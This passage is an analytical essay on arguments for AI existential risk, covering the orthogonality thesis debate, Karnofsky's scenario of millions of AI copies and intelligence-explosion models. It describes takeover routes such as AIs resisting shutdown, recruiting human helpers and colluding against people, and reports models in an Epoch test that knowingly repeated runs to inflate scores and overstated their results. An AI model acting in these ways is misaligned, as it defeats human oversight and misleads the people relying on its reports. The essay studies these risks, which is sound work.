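The second premise is a short form of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows its final goal, nearly every point is a possible agent. For example, a superintelligence could care only about calculating the decimals of pi, or only about making paperclips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

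### Two meanings in one argument

Müller and Cannon argue that the singularity claim is about general intelligence. They take Bostrom's superintelligence to have the same kind of intelligence as humans, but much more of it. But they say the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to whatever goal an agent has, without judging the goal. Bostrom does describe intelligence this way when he states the thesis, calling it skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

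Müller and Cannon accept both premises when each has its own meaning. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow from "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" that rivers have something that lends money. It doesn't help to say that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only the instrumental part of a general mind, and the rest of the mind might still limit its goals. They summarise the problem in a small table, given here in slightly different words:

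| | Can go with any goal? | Enough for existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Yes | Apparently not |
| General intelligence | Apparently not | Yes |

To repair the argument, someone would have to find one meaning that makes both premises true. They try each of the two in turn.

### General intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis is in doubt, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to believe that counting grains of sand was the purpose of life could come to think otherwise. Müller and Cannon expect an intellect far beyond ours to be capable of this too. Someone who disagrees could say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not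 act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon argue that all four answers conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

That fact shows only that some generally intelligent agents revise some of their goals, but the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* stresses that the thesis is only that the possible designs include both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. To refute it, one would have to show that practically every highly intelligent agent would give up a goal like making paperclips.

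### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis holds, but Müller and Cannon doubt that such an intelligence could threaten humanity. Programs such as AlphaGo are already better than any person at finding the means to win a game, and they pose no existential risk. A chess program processes nothing outside the chessboard. The board is its frame, the range of things that count as relevant to its problem.

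The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. Its goal is to play as well as possible. After improving itself, it works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would help. It might also study its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest way to win is to kill everyone. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer is dangerous only because it can reason outside the frame of chess moves, which they consider a mark of general intelligence. People do the same when they let a small child win because the point of the game is for both players to enjoy it.

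They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its frame as she does would stop before it realised that it should reflect on its goals.

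The example doesn't quite support their argument. The general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has changed only her means. The example would support the argument if she asked whether her side ought to win. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that phones Lee Sedol at night to make him play badly has the same structure, since the AI's frame widens from the board to the telephone network but its goal is still to win at Go.

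Müller and Cannon also list 14 thoughts that an imaginary superintelligent successor to AlphaGo might have. People who warn about existential risk supposedly think four are accessible to it: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help it, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The other ten are supposedly inaccessible, including the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between the two groups seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

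But there is a reason for it, since all four accessible thoughts help the program win, while most of the other ten do not. One exception may be the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which is useful to almost any agent. A search for ways to win at Go would therefore turn up the bribe, but the honour of refusing it would be of no use in that search, however wide the frame became.

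### One notion that might fit both

Two months after the paper appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to suppose that general intelligence contains anything more. In his view, a superintelligence would be very good at ethical reasoning, but it would use that skill, like its others, to achieve its goal.

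Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines the two notions. Müller and Cannon rightly classify it as instrumental, but the words "wide range" also exclude a program that can only play Go. If the argument uses this definition throughout, the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't change halfway through. It remains open whether an agent could have such wide ability without coming to question its goal.

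AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, looks like a superintelligent agent with a stable goal. Armstrong had earlier used it in *General Purpose Intelligence* to argue that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, at least in theory. When an online forum discussed Müller and Cannon's paper, one reader offered a version of AIXI with limited computing time as a counterexample, saying that it is clearly superintelligent and its goal never becomes unstable. Another reader answered that AIXI can't show that goals stay stable when an agent reasons about them, because it doesn't reason about its goals at all. A co-author added that they had said so in the paper, which does point out that AIXI has no room to revise its rewards.

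That answer is correct, but it concedes a lot. AIXI's frame is about as wide as possible, because it considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. If bribing an opponent would bring more reward, AIXI would eventually find out. So a wide frame does not require reflection on goals. One can still refuse to call AIXI generally intelligent, but then a system could be out of human control without being generally intelligent in that sense. AIXI is weaker evidence about real machines, because nobody can build it, and the machines people can build might acquire their breadth in a way that also makes their goals less stable.

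### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström then goes through the four answers that Müller and Cannon considered. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since people can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because in AI research a system's goal is by definition what it acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect, which might depend on its design. But he doubts it would often revise a final goal, even after reflecting on it.

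Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because making paperclips is still its goal. If keeping that goal would produce a million paperclips and switching only a thousand, it would keep it. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent would have, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources.

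There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its goal. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser accepts because that means more paperclips. Bostrom gives another case, in which an agent adopts the final goal of keeping its commitments and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to trade.

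The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer is too convenient, because anyone could use it to explain away any change of a final goal. Häggström later conceded that the answer was somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

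People seem to change their final goals. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't especially like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake. Perhaps that person already wanted to become someone who cares in this way. Häggström attributes much of our flexibility to confusion about our goals. He compares the single-minded AI to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

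Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She doesn't press it, and she never finishes the wall. She worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she never neglected the means to a goal she had at the time.

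A critic replied in a discussion of the paper that Marian was irrational at the moment she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and keeping the goal was necessary for that. Another critic wrote the disagreement as a choice between two sums that an agent might maximise:

Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) or Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ is what the agent values now, and *V*ₜ is what it will value at time *t*. An agent that maximises the first sum has a reason to protect its present values. An agent that maximises the second has a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve, such as wanting the sky to be up. Southan found it plausible that people will build AIs that protect their own values, but noted that this prediction depends on assumptions about how people build AI as well as on instrumental rationality.

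Häggström's reply can survive this. It depends on superintelligent agents judging their options by their present goals, which they might do even if rationality doesn't require it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would have some bias towards preserving them, though it wouldn't be certain to do so. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

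### Considering a moral claim, accepting it and caring about it

Häggström thinks that Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts conflates two meanings of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Every moral claim that people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but it may not be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence can make a claim harder to accept. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

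He then argues that the Go program would reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. On his account, the program takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins at Go, so the claim is false if the number of wins stays the same. This argument seems to overlook that a program that understands English knows what people mean by such words, whatever its own goal, just as a burglar knows what "theft" means.

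Häggström also has a better answer, which is to give the claim a fixed meaning, for example that killing everyone would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. The program might well accept this as true and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) bases its defence of the orthogonality thesis on this point. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no motive to act on them.

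Müller and Cannon considered whether an agent could have moral insight without being motivated by it, but objected that this view would need much defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The second objection seems wrong, since the thesis implies that an agent could know what is right and pursue paperclips anyway. They also considered relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, so that reflection has nothing to discover. They complained that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. But those people don't need it, because someone can believe that torture is objectively wrong and also that a very clever torturer is possible.

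### What would defeat the reply

Häggström's reply would fail if morality could move every sufficiently intelligent agent. He had discussed this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), and in his reply he names three views that would all have to be true:

- **Moral realism:** there are objective moral truths.
- **Moral cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. (Philosophers more often use the word for the view that moral statements can be true or false.)
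- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will act on it.

Without moral realism there is no moral truth to discover, without cognitivism the AI might not discover it, and without internalism the AI might not care about it. Häggström calls the combination of all three the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but does not claim to have refuted it.

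Its parts have respectable support. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism.

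The internalism in that survey is also weaker than the kind Häggström describes. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and at least a minimal motivation to act on it. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, so, as Bostrom points out, the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral beliefs do motivate.

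Dung also objects by pointing to amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. Some psychopaths may be examples. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement. They would say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so their view doesn't make such a superintelligence any less dangerous.

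This shows why the three views are hard to combine. Under internalism, an agent has moral knowledge only if it is moved by that knowledge. This makes it less obvious that intelligence is enough to acquire moral knowledge, as cognitivism requires. Bostrom allowed for this in 2012, when he wrote that an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some faculty needed to comprehend moral facts fully.

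Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Those values might not favour us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon reply that if human extinction were the best outcome, we should probably not call it a risk.

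Reflection might also change an AI's goals without leading it to moral truth. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that an AI able to reflect on its goals, and on whether it endorses them, might be substantially harder to control. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a mathematical picture in which an AI's goal moves through a space of possible goals until it settles. Under the orthogonality thesis it could settle almost anywhere, and under the Tall Order it could settle at only one point. There might also be, say, twenty stable points, three of them good for people, in which case designers would have to start the AI close enough to one of those three.

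Since nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, Häggström treats it as a matter of probability. Suppose someone gives it a 30 per cent chance of being true, thinks its truth would remove all risk, and otherwise puts the risk at 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent. His own estimate, for all existential risk from AI over a century, is roughly 10 per cent. These numbers are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, but in this example a moderate belief in the Tall Order lowers the estimated risk and still leaves most of it.

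### Do ability and good values develop together?

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser might be possible but hard to produce, because the training that made a system highly intelligent would usually give it moral abilities too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a historical case for a similar link. According to Dung's summary, he observed that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception.

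This is some evidence about people, who share a biology and are usually raised among other people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But the values connected to intelligence need not be good ones, since a tiger's intelligence also developed along with its needs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* likewise argues that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, so some values will shift as an agent's understanding improves. That could make a superintelligence's goals less arbitrary without making them kinder.

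For machines, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which designers can, within limits, train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems have found unintended ways to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung admits that this may not generalise. Perhaps only some rewards can produce a system that handles a wide range of difficult real-world problems, and the final goals of systems that learn in other ways are less clear.

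So the charge that the argument for existential risk is invalid seems to fail, but the argument needs more support than its two premises provide. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that a superintelligence could have a harmful goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more modest version of the thesis, which says that being very good at finding means doesn't guarantee having any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is enough to rule out complacency, but estimating the size of the risk also requires evidence about which goals training produces and how an agent would pursue them.

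People may find the modest version harder to believe than they should. Myers and Everett report in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. The inference is often correct for a colleague or a neighbour, whose intelligence developed alongside ordinary human concerns.

### Ethics as a gap in knowledge

If a mind can be generally intelligent without knowing any chemistry, perhaps it can also be so without knowing any ethics. Neither Müller and Cannon nor Häggström says this, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. An ignorant system, which lacks moral knowledge, differs from an indifferent one, which has the knowledge but is not moved by it, and from an unreflective one, which never considers moral questions.

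A system that knows no ethics is still generally intelligent if it could learn ethics, just as a judge who knows no chemistry is if he could learn chemistry. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) compares a superintelligence with a gap in its moral knowledge to one that denies evolution. Denying evolution would be strange in a mind that had studied the evidence, but not in one that had never come across it.

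A system that could never learn what people consider wrong couldn't predict what would shock a jury, start a feud or ruin a politician, so it would do badly in law, history, business and fiction as well as ethics. That would be strong evidence that its intelligence isn't general. But a system might predict all these reactions perfectly and still be unable to grasp objective moral truths, if there are any. This inability wouldn't affect its performance in any other domain, so it alone would hardly make the system's intelligence narrow.

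The argument for existential risk applies to a system that is ignorant of ethics, because that ignorance doesn't restrain it. Teaching it ethics makes it safer if its final goal is to do what is right, provided that it learns enough before it does something irreversible. If its final goal is to make paperclips, the same lessons may only teach it how to win people's trust.

Häggström and Dung have the indifferent system in mind, and the argument covers it most directly. It is general under every definition based on performance or learning, just as a brilliant psychopath is still generally intelligent. Internalists would say that it lacks real moral knowledge, but this would be an incapacity rather than a gap it could fill by study. The system can also be described using the distinction in *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) between intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, and wisdom, the ability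 to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. On most definitions, AGI requires only intelligence. Müller and Cannon treat the ability to ask that question as part of general intelligence, but the indifferent system can ask it too and doesn't act on the answer.

The unreflective system resembles Aristotle's sleeper, who knows grammar but isn't using it. Someone who has eaten meat for sixty years without wondering whether it is wrong can still wonder, and is no less generally intelligent for not having done so. AIXI is more extreme because it can't question its goal at all. It is general by Legg and Hutter's definition but not by the standard Müller and Cannon apply.

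The risk argument applies to the unreflective system unless and until reflection changes its goal. People could try to prompt such reflection by asking the system whether its goal is a good one. But a system can answer that question well in conversation and never consider it again when choosing what to do.

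## Whether human-level general intelligence is enough to be a threat

Even a generally intelligent machine with a harmful goal would have to be able to carry it out. One reassuring argument suggests that a machine at human level couldn't:

1. Humans have human-level general intelligence.
2. No single human can overpower humanity.
3. So a machine with human-level general intelligence could not overpower humanity either.

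People have human-level general intelligence, but no person has ever overpowered everyone else. Even the most powerful dictators depended on millions of people who obeyed them. So human-level general intelligence is not enough, by itself, to overpower everyone else. But a machine might have advantages that no person has, just as an army might conquer a country that one equally able soldier could not. Human history is also weak evidence about a machine that is "human-level" in the sense of matching a typical specialist in every field, because no person has ever done that.

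### Three hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs could be a threat because there could be so many of them. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He asks what would happen if such AIs turned against people, leaving aside why they might. His argument has three premises: that running a copy costs far less than training the original, that the copies would work together, and that they could keep people from switching them off.

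The first premise comes with a calculation. Karnofsky supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ elementary calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

It could instead run 317 million copies for one year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

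Now suppose that a copy can think ten times as fast if it gets ten times the computing power. The same budget can then run about 32 million copies, each of which does ten years of thinking in a year. The total amount of thinking is the same, but a problem that would occupy one person for a decade takes a copy one year. The copies also don't sleep. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 317 million years of continuous work equal about 1.4 billion years of full-time employment.

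These figures depend on assumptions that Karnofsky took from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training needed a tenth as much computing and each copy needed ten times as much to run, the training budget would be enough to run about 3 million copies. That is still more than the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces, but far below the world's population.

Each copy would also have to be able to do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A million copies that all fail at the same step of a job will not finish it, so Karnofsky's example describes a system somewhat more capable than those of November 2026.

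The premise about switching the machines off is harder to judge. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit human allies who rent servers for them, or exploit security flaws so that they appear to be working for a company while pursuing something else. He expects people to make this easier by putting AI in charge of businesses, robots and weapons because it is profitable. One objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people.

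Most of the argument depends on whether the AIs would cooperate. AIs from rival companies might have quite different goals, and some might do better by reporting a plot than by joining it. Copies of a single model would probably find it easier to cooperate, but having the same goal isn't always enough. Two copies working for different companies would be competitors if each wanted to maximise its own company's profits.

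### Speed and numbers are different advantages

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves when it gets more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do work that other animals can't. The first two don't require any individual mind to have abilities that people lack, so human-level intelligence could be a step towards them. A big company is not yet a collective superintelligence, which, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, has to vastly outperform every present-day system across many very general domains.

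Bostrom argues that machines could be fast because electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. But a machine may need far more steps than a brain to do the same work, so its mind wouldn't necessarily be faster by the same factor as its components.

Thinking faster helps with almost any mental task, but adding workers helps only if they can divide the task. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people will find it only a little sooner than one would. Companies and governments are often slower than the people in them because those people have to keep one another informed.

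One participant in the reading group doubted that having more researchers would help science much. He had counted significant advances in four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read or even notice most of what scientists publish. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each experiment he published had to be much harder than the one before. Copies of an AI might share information better than scientists do, but they would also run out of easy discoveries.

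Another question is whether copies of an AI are worth as much as different people. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote with a philosopher, assumes that doubling the computing power doubles the number of effective AI researchers. A critic objected that different researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies are identical. The philosopher replied that a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less able people, while every copy is as good as the original and can retrain in a new speciality. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots.

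Both have a point, and the difference between them matters a great deal when there are many copies. Suppose that research effort grows as *N*^γ, where *N* is the number of copies. If γ is 1, then 300 million copies do 300 million times as much as one. If γ is 0.5, they do only about 17,000 times as much, which would make them comparable to a formidable research institute but not to a second civilisation.

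### From human level to far beyond it

A human-level machine might also be dangerous because of what it could build. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the runaway process he expected once machines were better than people at designing machines. He began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not simply issuing a warning.

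His argument starts from a machine far above human level, but human-level machines might be enough to start the process. People of ordinary human intelligence already improve AI every year, so millions of machines with the skills of AI researchers could presumably speed this up. There is also no obvious reason for development to stop exactly at human level. Skull size and the body's energy supply limit a brain but not a data centre. Developers could proceed slowly and study human-level systems before building anything stronger, but they would first have to recognise that they had reached that level.

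How fast the process would go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Bostrom puts this as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one unit of improvement. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so the effort equals its intelligence, *I*. Suppose also that it starts at an intelligence of 1 and initially improves by 1 unit per year.

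| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | *I* after 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | 2 | 4 | Infinite |
| Stays constant | *I* | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

All three systems start out improving at the same rate. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the first row can describe only part of the process. But it explains how the gap between human level and superintelligence could close within months.

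Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the first row is the least likely. Each unit of research effort on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law) only by spending far more. Bostrom had supported the first row by imagining that a constant research effort produced this growth. Drug research also became less productive. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

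Thorstad adds that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for an experiment. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need 10 days, so faster thinking could speed up the project at most tenfold. He also doubts that more powerful hardware brings a proportional increase in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

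These are good reasons not to assume unlimited growth, but weaker reasons to rule out a fast period that ends somewhere above human level. *Rebooting the singularity* contends that such a period would be nearly as worrying for safety. These reasons also do little to weaken Karnofsky's argument about numbers, because it doesn't require superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that an argument of that kind is possible but thinks its defenders have more to prove. If powerful AI arrives slowly, rivals and governments have time to react. If it has only ordinary abilities, such as hacking and making money, the argument's defenders have to show in detail how these could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do. Karnofsky's account of servers and human allies is a sketch, as he acknowledges.

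### Can models invent better ways to train models?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of the step that an intelligence explosion depends on. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published a good one, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen that paper or could use the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to think of an idea, test it and decide when to give up, all without help. Epoch then compared the improvement each AI achieved with that from the human technique.

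On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But its method, which seems to have copied older ones, slowed training. The figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch corrected for this and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Their reports overstated how new and useful the methods were, so a person would have had to check everything.

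The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper, so the test could not show whether they would have come up with the idea themselves. Even so, neither fully matched the original result, apparently because the idea was also hard to carry out.

An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a budget of $3,000 each. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both, citing weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions, among other faults. The researchers also found that the agents kept pursuing ideas that weren't working.

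This may seem odd given that AI has solved famous mathematical problems. One explanation is that a computer can check a proof, while it is much harder to check whether a research question deserves another week. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this distinction between narrow tasks with verifiable answers and research as a whole. Still, two experiments covering three questions are a small sample, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. The results are evidence that AI could not run the whole research process alone in 2026, but they don't rule out that it was already speeding up human researchers.

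### General services without a general agent

The arguments so far assume that general ability would belong to agents with goals of their own. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a large collection of AI services that translate, design circuits, write software, or develop new services on request. Together they could cover any task, including improving AI, but each would do a limited job and then stop, and none would have a plan for the world. AI could therefore improve quickly and become superhuman in every field without any agent improving itself to reach a goal.

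Drexler also separates generality from danger, but at a different point from Thorstad. He suggests that a collection of AI services can be general even if none of them is a general agent, much as a city can supply almost any skill although no resident has them all. This seems possible, but customers will pay for a system that runs a project for weeks without supervision, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires "highly autonomous" systems. People can also combine services into an agent, either deliberately or by having one service direct the rest. Drexler offers a safer way to build general AI, but companies may not choose it.

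### Blue cars and red cars

Yudkowsky doubts that a general system can be made safe by leaving out some particular knowledge. He imagines a proposal to build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things, so that it couldn't hurt anyone even if something went wrong. He compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving either kind means steering, braking and coping with roads that nobody described in advance. A system that can do this with every blue car would need very little change to do it with a red one. Its designers would have to add something special to stop it, and if that addition failed, the system would be able to drive red cars.

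The opposite mistake is to assume that an ability requires general intelligence when it doesn't, as some forecasters did with Go. Some abilities develop together and others separately, so whether a gap in a system's knowledge protects people depends on how close the missing domain is to what the system already knows.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models that were ignorant of biology relevant to weapons but otherwise normal. A program searched the training text for words from a list of suspicious terms and passed documents that contained fewer than two, which were more than 90 per cent of the total. The stricter of two filters removed all the rest. With the milder one, a small language model reviewed the suspicious documents in the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters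 (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without the filters.

To measure the gap, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. A model that always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

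The filtered models also resisted learning the forbidden subject when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about it, in up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. But an attacker could easily continue for longer, since 300 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and the extra training took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle might be finding enough good text, since the set of documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

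Supplying the information directly was much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and included a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt.

Learning the rest of biology did not give the models the missing facts, but it did give them the skill to read and use those facts. How much safety this gap in knowledge provides depends on what else the model can reach. The gap is a real obstacle for someone who has only the model and no expertise, but a much smaller one for an agent that can search the internet, provided that the information is there. The experiment probably understates what a more capable system could do, because these were small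 models and a stronger one might work out missing facts from related ones. It may also overstate it, since answering a question from a passage is far easier than mastering a field.

Filtering is also poorly suited to the threat Karnofsky describes, in which AIs would need to persuade people, manage money, write software and find flaws in it. An AI without these ordinary skills couldn't do the work that companies want it for. A developer can still sell an office assistant after deleting most texts about pathogens, but not after deleting everything about money or persuasion.

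### Dangerous without being general, and general without being dangerous

A system needn't be general to do great harm. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but this single-purpose system might have helped to start a nuclear war. Müller and Cannon allow that AI with only instrumental intelligence could be dangerous. One of Schneider's savant systems might be superhuman at breaking into computers but unable to follow a film.

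A system with general intelligence may lack the means to harm people or a goal that would lead it to do so. A single human-level machine running slowly on an isolated computer would be about as threatening as a clever prisoner. A much more capable machine that cared about people could overpower them but would have no reason to.

For that reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drops the word "general" from the central conditions of his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks instead whether a system has three properties:

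- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world represents, reasonably accurately, what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

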